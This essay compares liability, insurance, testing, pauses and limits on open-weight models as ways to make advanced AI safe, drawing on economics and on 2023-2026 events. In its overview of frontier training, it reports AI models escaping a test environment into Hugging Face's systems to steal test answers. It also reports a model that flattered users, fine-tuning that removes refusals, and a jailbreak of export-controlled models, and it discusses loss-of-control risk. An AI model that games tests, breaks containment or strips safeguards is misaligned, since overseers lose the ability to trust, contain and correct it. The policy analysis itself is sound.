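# How to make AI safe: markets and regulation, a pause in development, or limits on open-weight models

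## The three policies and what each is meant to prevent

The main proposals for how governments could keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm fall into three groups. The first relies on tools that governments already use for cars, drugs and banks: liability for damage, insurance, taxes, compulsory disclosure, audits, tests and licences. The second would slow or halt work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The third would restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

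Two claims are in dispute. One is that market and regulatory tools are enough to make AI safe, and the other is that they do it better than a pause or limits on open-weight models would. Some people hold only one of these claims. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opposes a ban on open-weight models and prefers compulsory testing, but he does not promise that the ordinary tools will be enough. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that more aggressive measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material.

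### How a frontier model is trained and released

A frontier model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights determine how the model behaves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. They first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the network processes this data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for the answers they want. They also use these methods to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Then they build a product around the model, with a chat window,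 web access and filters that block harmful questions and answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The policies act at different points in this sequence. A pause acts on training; testing rules and limits on open weights usually act at release; and liability acts after harm has occurred. The timing matters because a model can do damage before anyone releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One of the two was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A rule requiring tests only before release would not have covered the prototype.

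Developers can release a model with different degrees of access. A company may offer its model through an app, let other firms' software send requests to it, or let customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. In all these cases, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and the model counts as closed. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Most such releases leave out the training data and code, so the usual name for them, "open source", overstates how open they are.

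### What changes once the weights are public

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is open-weight and has more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take down a dangerous model, which deters casual users, but copies remain on private disks, and a correction reaches only the people who choose to install it.

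Developers who release a model's weights also lose the ability to monitor its use directly. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for a pattern of attempted hacking and close the account. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that once a model has been downloaded, there is no central point from which to observe its use. Developers can hide identifying signals in the weights to trace altered copies back to their source, but these signals are harder to preserve in an open model. They can also study abuse of comparable closed services to infer what users of the open model are probably doing, though this is much less reliable than direct observation.

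Releasing a model's weights also makes its safeguards easy to remove. Users who run the model on their own computers can leave out the external filters, and they can train away the refusals built into the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that a few dozen training examples can remove these refusals in minutes. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models exist in versions fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

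*The Open-Weight Paradox* nevertheless argues against restriction. Researchers carried out the same fine-tuning attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service, so a rule aimed at open weights would leave part of the weakness in place. However, the seller of a fine-tuning service can inspect the training examples, reject them or withdraw the altered model, while nobody can do this for a copy on a private machine.

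The benefits of open weights come from the same lack of central control. A hospital can keep patients' data on its own computers, a small firm can adapt a model to a neglected language, and researchers can examine the model itself instead of sending it questions through a company's service. DeepSeek's R1 let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier. Whether a given release adds much danger beyond what existing models already allow (its marginal risk) is a separate question. A ban on open releases would not prevent the theft of a closed model's weights, which could put them in criminal hands. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

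### Four kinds of harm

Whether ordinary tools are enough depends on the harm. Everyday harm to users includes fraud, fake intimate images, faulty code and misleading advice. There are many such cases, each limited in size, so courts and insurers can learn from them. Nearly all American states already prohibit faked intimate images of people who did not consent, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*.

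Lawsuits are less effective at deterring misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the person responsible is hiding and the damage may exceed what any company could pay. A firm that could not pay is "judgment-proof", and the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Amodei expects biology to favour the attacker strongly, since a defence against a new pandemic virus takes years even when all goes well.

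Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for this. The break-in at Hugging Face was not a case of it either, because Hugging Face contained the intrusion and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype. Still, the models had got past barriers built to hold them, and had done so only to score well on a test. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors faster, adds to the worry because people would have less time to understand each generation before the next one arrived.

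Concentration of power is the danger that whoever controls the strongest AI, whether a government or a company, gains dominance that nobody can undo. Amodei mainly fears an authoritarian state with permanent military superiority, but he also doubts that companies can safely hold such systems without checks.

| Harm | Market and regulatory tools | Pause or pacing | Limits on open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
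| Everyday harm to users | Main target, through liability, insurance and disclosure | Little effect, since existing models stay in use | Little effect on harm from closed products |
| Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Testing and licensing; liability only in part | Delays stronger models, leaves released ones alone | Main target |
| Loss of control | Testing, if it covers models used inside companies | Main target | Preserves the option of switching a model off |
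| Concentration of power | Checks on companies, though costly rules may favour large ones | May help whoever does not slow down | May worsen it by leaving fewer suppliers |

In the bottom row, a policy that reduces one harm can increase another. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, argues that reliance on a few closed models would leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers and create single points of failure. A pause raises the same problem between countries. American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many of the letter's signatories have a commercial interest in open models because they build on them or sell the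 chips that run them, and the closed laboratories stand to gain from greater scrutiny of their open rivals, as Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

### The tools on the market and regulatory side

- Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, owed either when care was lacking (negligence) or regardless of care (strict liability).
- Insurance passes the bill to an insurer, which can charge careless firms more or refuse to cover them.
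- A tax puts a price in advance on an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and that its parties therefore have no reason to count.
- Disclosure rules oblige developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents.
- Audits bring in an outsider to check whether a company does what it says it does.
- Pre-release testing examines the model itself for dangerous abilities or behaviour before people can use it.
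- Licensing forbids a company to train or release certain models until an authority has given permission.

Supporters of one of these tools often oppose another. Jeremy Howard, an AI developer whom Willison (2024) quotes, rejected liability for the makers of models. He argued that they cannot prevent all misuse of a general-purpose tool, just as the developer of a web browser cannot, and that under such liability only big businesses with large legal teams would dare to build models. He would instead regulate the use of models in health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, objects to compulsory testing. Fortune (2026) reported that he called the agency it would need "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues and a disadvantage against China.

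The tools can also replace one another. Ball (2025) proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers who volunteer. In exchange, the developers would be protected from tort liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, when customers misuse their models. California's 2025 disclosure law, SB 53, also relies little on the threat of paying for damage. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it caps penalties at $1 million.

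Amodei's proposal of June 2026 is at the strict end. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Government could then block or reverse a release. The tester might be a public agency or part of a regulatory market, in which government sets the safety outcomes and licenses private bodies that compete to oversee companies. It is reasonable to call this an ordinary tool, since aircraft makers face similar requirements, but it is much stricter than relying on courts and insurers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a more gradual approach, in which government avoids overregulation for now and builds up its capacity to act later.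 It also argues that gains in safety don't always require giving up progress.

### Pauses, pacing and two kinds of ban

A pause halts the training of models beyond a stated level, either for a set time or until a condition is met. It can apply to the whole industry or to only one firm. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the Hugging Face incident forced his company to pause its own training.

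Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Anthropic had distinguished less carefully between slowing and pausing in June, when it said that the world should have the option "to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026).

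Bans on open models also come in two forms. A ban on the category forbids anyone to release open-weight models, or those above some level of ability. A ban on use lets the models circulate but forbids companies in one country to run them. The American argument of July 2026 began with reports that some officials wanted limits on use, chiefly of Chinese models; the Commerce Department had considered blocking access to Chinese companies' models a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). Amodei opposed both forms in a statement that Anthropic published in reply to the industry's letter. He wrote that people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on use would protect American AI companies from competition without reducing the danger of misuse. That seems right, though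 such a ban might still make sense for a different aim, which is to depend less on a foreign supplier.

### Where the policies overlap

A regulator with the power to block releases can halt a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It wrote that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

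Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its reasoning holds if it is true that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to evade. A standard of perfection would then stop every release. The company did not object to the power itself, but wanted a law with a transparent and fair procedure behind it. *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Fable 5 returned the next day. For two and a half weeks the order had resembled a pause, but it covered only two models and did not forbid Anthropic to go on training. Dean Ball, who had proposed the certification scheme, called the order "cartoonish" but speculated that people worried about existential risk might welcome it because it could slow development (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables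 Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Testing can similarly turn into a ban on open weights, depending on how the test is designed. Suppose a closed and an open model have the same dangerous knowledge of biology. If the examiner tests both as shipped, with refusals and filters working, both may pass, but we learn little from the result about what the open model will do after an evening of fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore holds that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to include malicious fine-tuning. The closed model can still pass that test because of its safeguards, while the open one must pass without most of them. The best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A rule that treats all models alike could therefore exclude every open model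 above some level of ability.

Unlike a ban on all open models, such a rule would allow them again once somebody found safeguards that survive tampering. There has been some progress on such safeguards. Removing texts about biological hazards from one model's training data made it more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as safeguards added after training did. Amodei wants to test whether an open model's risks are manageable rather than assume the answer.

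Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests allowing models into the American market only if they pass such tests, including Chinese open models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. That would govern what businesses buy, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading the weights from a server abroad. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, with China taking part, to be effective.

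## Before 2023: liability, taxes and safety rules

Economists and lawyers worked out the strengths and weaknesses of most of these tools long before anyone proposed them for AI. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm strangers and subsidising those that benefit them. A factory owner pays for coal and wages but not for cleaning the neighbours' dirty laundry, so he makes more smoke than he would if he had to pay for that too. In the version that became standard, the tax on each unit of smoke equals the damage done by one more unit. The owner then cuts his smoke for as long as cutting costs less than the tax, and the government doesn't have to tell him how to do it.

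Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the two sides can sometimes settle the matter themselves. Suppose the smoke does $100 of damage and a filter costs $60. If the neighbours have a legal right to clean air, the owner buys the filter, because paying for the damage would cost him more. If the owner has a right to make smoke, the neighbours can offer him $80 to install the filter, and both sides gain. The filter is installed in both cases, and the legal right only affects who pays for it. This works only if the two sides can bargain easily, and Coase stressed that they usually can't. Where smoke reaches many people, he thought direct regulation might well do better.

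An AI developer and a hospital that buys its model can bargain, as Coase described, and agree in their contract who pays for a wrong diagnosis. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, adds that customers who fully understand a product's dangers will pay less for a risky one, which gives the seller a reason to be careful even without lawsuits. Liability becomes useful when customers misjudge the danger. But the people who might die in an engineered pandemic have no contract with the developer, and billions of them could not practically negotiate one. For that kind of harm, the choice is between taxes, liability and rules.

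### Liability and the firm that cannot pay

Suppose a firm spends x on care, the chance of an accident is then p(x), and an accident causes harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the firm pays h after every accident, so its own expected cost is the same sum, and it chooses the best level of care out of self-interest. The court only has to observe the harm.

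A negligence rule also leads to the right level of care if the court sets the standard correctly. But a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the risky activity. Shavell gives research and development as an example of behaviour that is hard to write into a standard of care. A court will find it much easier to judge whether an AI developer tested a model properly than whether it should have been training such models so quickly.

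Both rules fail when the firm can't pay for the damage. Suppose a precaution costs an AI developer $3 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. The expected damage (the chance multiplied by the loss) falls from $10 billion a year to $2 billion, and that $8 billion reduction is well worth $3 billion to society. But a firm with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that. Its expected loss falls from $0.5 billion a year to $0.1 billion, so it would be spending $3 billion to save $0.4 billion.

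This is the judgment-proof problem. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) represents it by changing the total that the firm minimises to x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}, where y is the firm's assets, q is the chance that anyone sues it after an accident, and min{h, y} is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The table applies this formula to the example.

| Rule | Expected yearly bill without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving | Worth $3 billion to the firm? |
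| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability, assets of $1 trillion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability, assets of $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | No |
| The same, with a 50% chance of a lawsuit | $0.25 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.2 billion | No |
| Negligence, assets of $50 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion | No |
| Tax equal to expected damage | $10 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | Yes |

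Under strict liability, the firm would need $375 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Some technology companies have a higher stock market value than that, so liability might be enough to make them take the precaution in this example. But much of an AI company's market value rests on hopes for future profits, and the disaster could wipe out that value before any court reached a judgment. If the disaster were ten times as bad, society would gain $80 billion from the precaution, but the firm would still save only $0.4 billion.

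A firm that has already caused a ruinous accident has even less reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that years may pass between the accident and the judgment. During that time, the firm may take a gamble that could earn enough to save it, since it is likely to go bankrupt anyway. For an AI developer, the obvious gamble is to race faster towards a more powerful model.

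The tax solves this problem because it falls due before any harm, when the firm is still solvent. But to set the tax, the state has to know the 1% and the 0.2%, and nobody has figures that good for AI. A rule that orders the precaution requires less information. The regulator must know only that the precaution works and is worth more than it costs, which in this example would be true even if the disaster were only half as likely. Shavell lists remedies besides regulation. The law can require a minimum level of assets, punish individuals under criminal law, or extend liability to someone who has some control over the party that can't pay. Compulsory insurance and punitive damages are further possibilities, which lawyers later developed for AI.

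### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, reduced the choice between lawsuits and rules to four considerations:

- whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk
- whether the party that causes the harm could pay for it
- whether that party might escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

He thought existing law was broadly sensible on these points. If a man cuts down a tree and it lands on his neighbour's garage, the law leaves the matter to the courts, because he knew more about the tree than any official could, he can probably afford the repair, and it is clear who did it. But governments directly regulate the risks from nuclear accidents, asbestos and drugs with harmful side effects, because the losses can exceed a company's assets and cancer victims often can't prove what caused their illness.

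It is usually best to use both liability and regulation. In Shavell's numerical example, each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. A regulator who can't tell the parties apart has to set one standard for all, so the less dangerous spend too much on care and the more dangerous too little. When each party had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of facing a lawsuit, liability alone did better than such a standard, and combining the two did better still. The regulator could then lower the required spending on care from about $86 to $70, because the threat of lawsuits made most parties do more than the minimum. When each party had only $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of facing a lawsuit, adding liability to the standard made no improvement.

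In the AI example above, the firm's assets cover a twentieth of the loss, a far smaller share than any in Shavell's illustration. His model therefore supports setting rules in advance for disasters on that scale and using lawsuits for smaller harms that a developer can pay for.

### Frontier developers and publishers of open weights

Frontier developers seem to be good candidates for liability if the test is who knows most about the risks. Ramakrishnan describes an enormous gap in technical expertise between the leading companies and everyone else, including regulators, courts and academic experts. But Shavell's argument assumes that the party that knows more will act on what it knows. Developers do not yet understand some of the worst risks, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages them from investigating, because plaintiffs can use the results in court. Developers who underestimate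 the danger will also take too little care under liability, even if they could pay for any harm they caused. In an extension of his model, Shavell found that regulation does better when the true risk is much higher than the parties believe and the regulator knows it. It is far from certain that a regulator would know this about AI, so comparing what each side knows does not settle whether liability or regulation would work better.

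With open weights, the person who fine-tunes the model to write malicious code knows most about the danger, and the theory would hold that person liable. But they may be anonymous, abroad and poor.

Developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, which is a reason not to rely on liability for either catastrophes or open-weight models. An AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Publishers of open weights also differ greatly in wealth, from Meta to a university group, though their models might enable the same harm. Heavy liability would therefore deter the richest publishers most and leave releases to those with the fewest assets to lose.

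Open and closed models differ most in the chance of escaping a lawsuit. After an attack with a closed model, investigators may be able to use the developer's records. An open model run on a private machine may leave no records, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. The attacker may also have used a version that several strangers had altered in turn. Even if investigators trace it to the original publisher, American law offers limited help. According to Ramakrishnan, courts have generally refused to impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities on people who merely sell dangerous items such as guns.

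In theory, courts can correct for harm that is hard to trace by increasing damages. If victims can identify the responsible party only one time in ten, courts can award ten times the damage, so that the firm's expected payment equals the harm. Shavell gives this as the general rule. But it makes the judgment-proof problem worse, since the firm now needs ten times the assets. A large company that could have paid for a $20 billion cyberattack perhaps couldn't pay a $200 billion judgment.

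Another difficulty with holding the publisher responsible for what users do is that it gives up control over them when it releases the weights. Control is the usual reason for making one party pay for another's wrongdoing, as when an employer pays for an employee's. The publisher's only real decision is whether to release the weights, and in what condition. A rule that applies at release would influence that decision more directly than a lawsuit years later.

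Costs are less decisive. Liability has an advantage because court cases happen only after something goes wrong, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Inspecting the handful of frontier developers would be cheap compared with the sums at stake, but inspecting everyone who adapts an open model would not be.

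Pigou's subsidies also matter for open models. Publishing a model's weights benefits others, for example by letting outsiders do safety research, but the publisher collects little of that value. If publishers are liable for all the harm and get no credit for the benefits, they will release too few models. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability for AI, has proposed grants, tax credits and prizes to make up for this. Ramakrishnan doubts that these would work, because a general subsidy would keep the developer in business without changing its incentives on each request. When a user asked for code that could be useful or harmful, the developer would still be liable for the harm and would still prefer to refuse.

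The two also disagree about how much to rely on the courts. In Lawfare, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors gave tort law a secondary role and said that, if forced to choose, we should probably prefer regulation. Weil answered that the central problem of frontier AI is a negative externality and that liability deals with it directly. He is right about the problem, and his solution follows for harms that a company can pay for. But for a trillion-dollar harm, liability needs some way to make the company account for a loss it can't pay.

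### Taxes, caps and a pause

A government can regulate by setting a price or a quantity. For example, it can tax pollution or fix how much to allow. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed that the two are equivalent under perfect information, because for every quantity there is a price that leads firms to choose it. They differ only when the regulator is unsure of the costs.

Let q be the amount of something good, such as clean air or safety, with benefits B(q) and costs C(q). B″ measures how the benefit of one more unit changes as q grows. It is negative, since each extra unit is worth less than the last. C″ measures how fast the cost of one more unit rises. The regulator's error about that cost has variance σ². Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is then:

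Δ ≈ σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

If Δ is positive, the price is better. The second term is the gain from flexibility. Under a price, firms supply less safety when it turns out to be expensive and more when it turns out to be cheap, which saves money. The first term is the damage from the same flexibility, because the amount of safety varies. With σ² and C″ both equal to 1, Δ is 0.375 if the benefit curves gently (B″ = −0.25), which favors the price, and −1.5 if it curves sharply (B″ = −4), which favors the quantity limit. In general, a quantity limit is better if the benefits curve more than the costs.

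In terms of harm, this means that marginal damage rises steeply. If a little more pollution would make a river unfit for swimming, a tax set even slightly too low could lead firms to pollute past that point. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price per flight would find the cheapest planes, but it would be a disaster if too few turned up, so it is better to order the planes to fly.

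Some people expect AI to be like this, moderately dangerous up to some level of capability and extremely dangerous soon after. A pause would then work like a quantity limit. It would cap the size of training runs regardless of how much progress was lost, whereas a tax on large runs would let a company exceed that size by paying the tax if the expected reward were big enough.

Two other results in the paper favour a limit. A price has less of an advantage when there are few producers and their costs are similar. AI has only a few frontier developers, and they use similar methods. A price also does worse if safety is most expensive when it is most valuable. This seems likely for AI, since the model that a company would lose most by delaying may also be the most dangerous one.

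But a pause only partly resembles the limit in Weitzman's model. His regulator limits the source of harm, or something close to it. A pause usually limits computation, and better algorithms can make models more capable, and so more dangerous, without using more computation. A national pause also leaves the world total uncontrolled. And Weitzman's regulator picks the quantity that maximizes expected benefits minus costs, while a pause often starts from the technology's current level.

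In Weitzman's framework, the case for a fixed limit over a tax is weaker if we are sure that a dangerous threshold exists but have no idea where it is. Each further step in capability then adds about the same expected damage as the last, so the expected damage curve is nearly straight even though the real one rises steeply at the threshold. Someone who wants a pause because of that steep rise needs at least a rough idea of where the threshold is, or a different argument, such as that the time gained would be used to find it. That argument supports a temporary pause, because the limit can change as people learn.

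### Ignorance, bad timing and capture

All these rules depend on a competent regulator. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy uses is scattered among millions of people, each familiar with the circumstances of a particular time and place, and that no central authority can gather it. Amodei accepts a version of this argument for AI, writing that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, which makes their rules ineffective and burdensome.

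Hayek's point is a good reason for modesty, but it doesn't favour taxes over rules. As Weitzman noted, a regulator needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity. He added that large companies are free to run their own departments by internal prices but almost never do. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a limited scale and gone back to ordinary planning. Negligence has the same problem, since the court has to work out how much care was right. Only strict liability avoids it, but strict liability fails against judgment-proof firms, which can't pay the damages they owe. A regulator can also require developers to hand over test results, which a market price for AI services would not reveal.

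The Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that a technology is easy to control while it is young, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, too many people depend on the technology to change it easily. Amodei's answer is to require disclosure first, to find out what the dangers are, and binding tests once they are clear. He says this is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025 and asked for compulsory testing in 2026.

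The answer works if the warning comes well before the disaster and the law can change in between. Amodei himself is uneasy about the second condition. He notes that Congress can take several years to act, and that the first steps in 2026 were already at least a year behind the technology. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that can be corrected later. That counts in favour of keeping the most dangerous weights closed until more is known, since a company can publish them later but can't take them back. It also counts in favour of a pause with an end date, though if some risks only appear in stronger models, a pause may delay learning about them as well as the danger.

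Regulatory capture means that the regulated industry comes to control the regulator. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is normal, because companies have much more at stake in a rule than any single voter does. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. An AI licensing office could protect the leading laboratories from newcomers in the same way.

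One reply is to separate safety rules from limits on competition. The United States abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1980s and let new airlines in, but kept its aviation safety agency. Amodei similarly proposes limiting the power to block a model to four named dangers, with protection against political favouritism. This helps, though a safety test that costs millions will still keep some small firms out.

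The courts are also less independent of the industry than they look. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the frontier laboratories founded and staff many of the leading independent testing groups, and that many of them probably still own shares in their old companies. The groups also need the laboratories' permission to examine their models, Ramakrishnan notes. A victim who sues would have to find expert witnesses among the same people. A legal right of access for testers would at least remove the need for permission. Regulatory capture is a more serious worry for licences, which officials grant one company at a time, than for a pause that applies to everyone above a fixed amount of computation. The leading companies would have less reason to lobby for a pause, since it would give their rivals time to catch up.

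## 2023: the call for a six-month pause

A pause in AI training became a public demand in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. If companies could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Work on existing models could continue.

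During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and independent experts would audit the protocols. Along with the pause, the signatories asked for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, certification, public money for safety research and liability for harm caused by AI. Several of these are ordinary tools that people often present as the alternative to a pause.

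Business Insider counted 1,125 early signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also signed, as Mila, the institute he founded, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The total later reached 31,810, which shows how widespread the worry was but is weaker evidence of support for a six-month pause in particular. Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, called the letter a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported. He thought people signed it to show support for one or another of the stronger positions behind it.

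### Yudkowsky's worldwide halt and PauseAI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on artificial general intelligence since 2001, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME on 29 March, he argued that an AI much smarter than people, built with anything like the methods of the day, would most likely kill everyone. He argued that engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one. He thought making such a system safe could easily take thirty years, so six months would achieve almost nothing.

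Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every such chip sold and cap the computation used in training, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, he said, members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. Some critics read this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky answered that he opposed the first use of nuclear weapons and had only been frank about what enforcing a treaty can involve. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

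The essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, also divided readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. One reader thought the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. That fairly describes the disagreement over airstrikes on a nuclear power, but it doesn't help much in judging milder measures, since a 5% chance of extinction would still justify considerable delay.

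In May 2023 Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht. The letter inspired its name, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The group held its first protest on 23 May, choosing Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. PauseAI (2023) demanded an international summit on the risks of AI and a pause until governments were sufficiently prepared. Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park that November, and PauseAI protested outside. According to its *About Us*, the group now wants frontier development to stop until people can prove that it is safe and keep it under democratic control, a stricter condition than the one it set in 2023.

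### The argument for a pause

The campaigners disagreed about how long a pause should last, but their reasoning had much in common:

1. AI companies may soon train systems that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, or how to check reliably that they are.
3. Competition keeps any single company from waiting until somebody does.
4. A pause would gain time, and people would use it to improve safety research and regulation.
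5. The delay and its side effects would do less harm than the catastrophe it makes less likely.

Therefore companies should stop together, and if they will not, governments should make them.

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a debate on whether to push for a pause. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, so they argued mainly about how the time would be used and what the side effects would be. Alexander, who summed up the debate, reported that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. Most people expected companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big training run, so the pause might not have stopped anything. This was at least partly right, since Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. But Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, so a pause might have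 delayed at least one company.

### What the time would be for

Yudkowsky complained that nobody had a plan for surviving after the six months. David Manheim, of the research organisation ALTER, shared part of this worry and thought a pause would be useful only if governments used it to build institutions that would reduce the risk afterwards. He wanted them to start by monitoring computing power, making clear that existing laws apply to AI and committing to an international regulatory system. An agency would then examine new frontier models for signs of danger and quickly approve small or familiar systems. The pause would last until the agency was ready, rather than for a fixed period.

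Holly Elmore, who organised protests for a pause, did not think a pause needed such a definite plan. She wrote to Alexander that most campaigners wanted a long pause, during which safety research might succeed or regulation might arrive. If safe AI proved impossible, people would at least stay alive in the meantime. This position is consistent, but it amounts to an argument for an open-ended halt.

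Other participants wanted to save the pause for later, which Alexander called a "surgical pause". Safety researchers learn more from advanced models, so a month of pause just before dangerous AI arrives may be more useful than a month in 2023. If Western companies were two years ahead of China, they could stop for slightly less than two years and still be ahead. A single leading company could do the same alone. But the plan depends on recognising the right moment and knowing the size of the lead, and in 2023 nobody could judge either with confidence.

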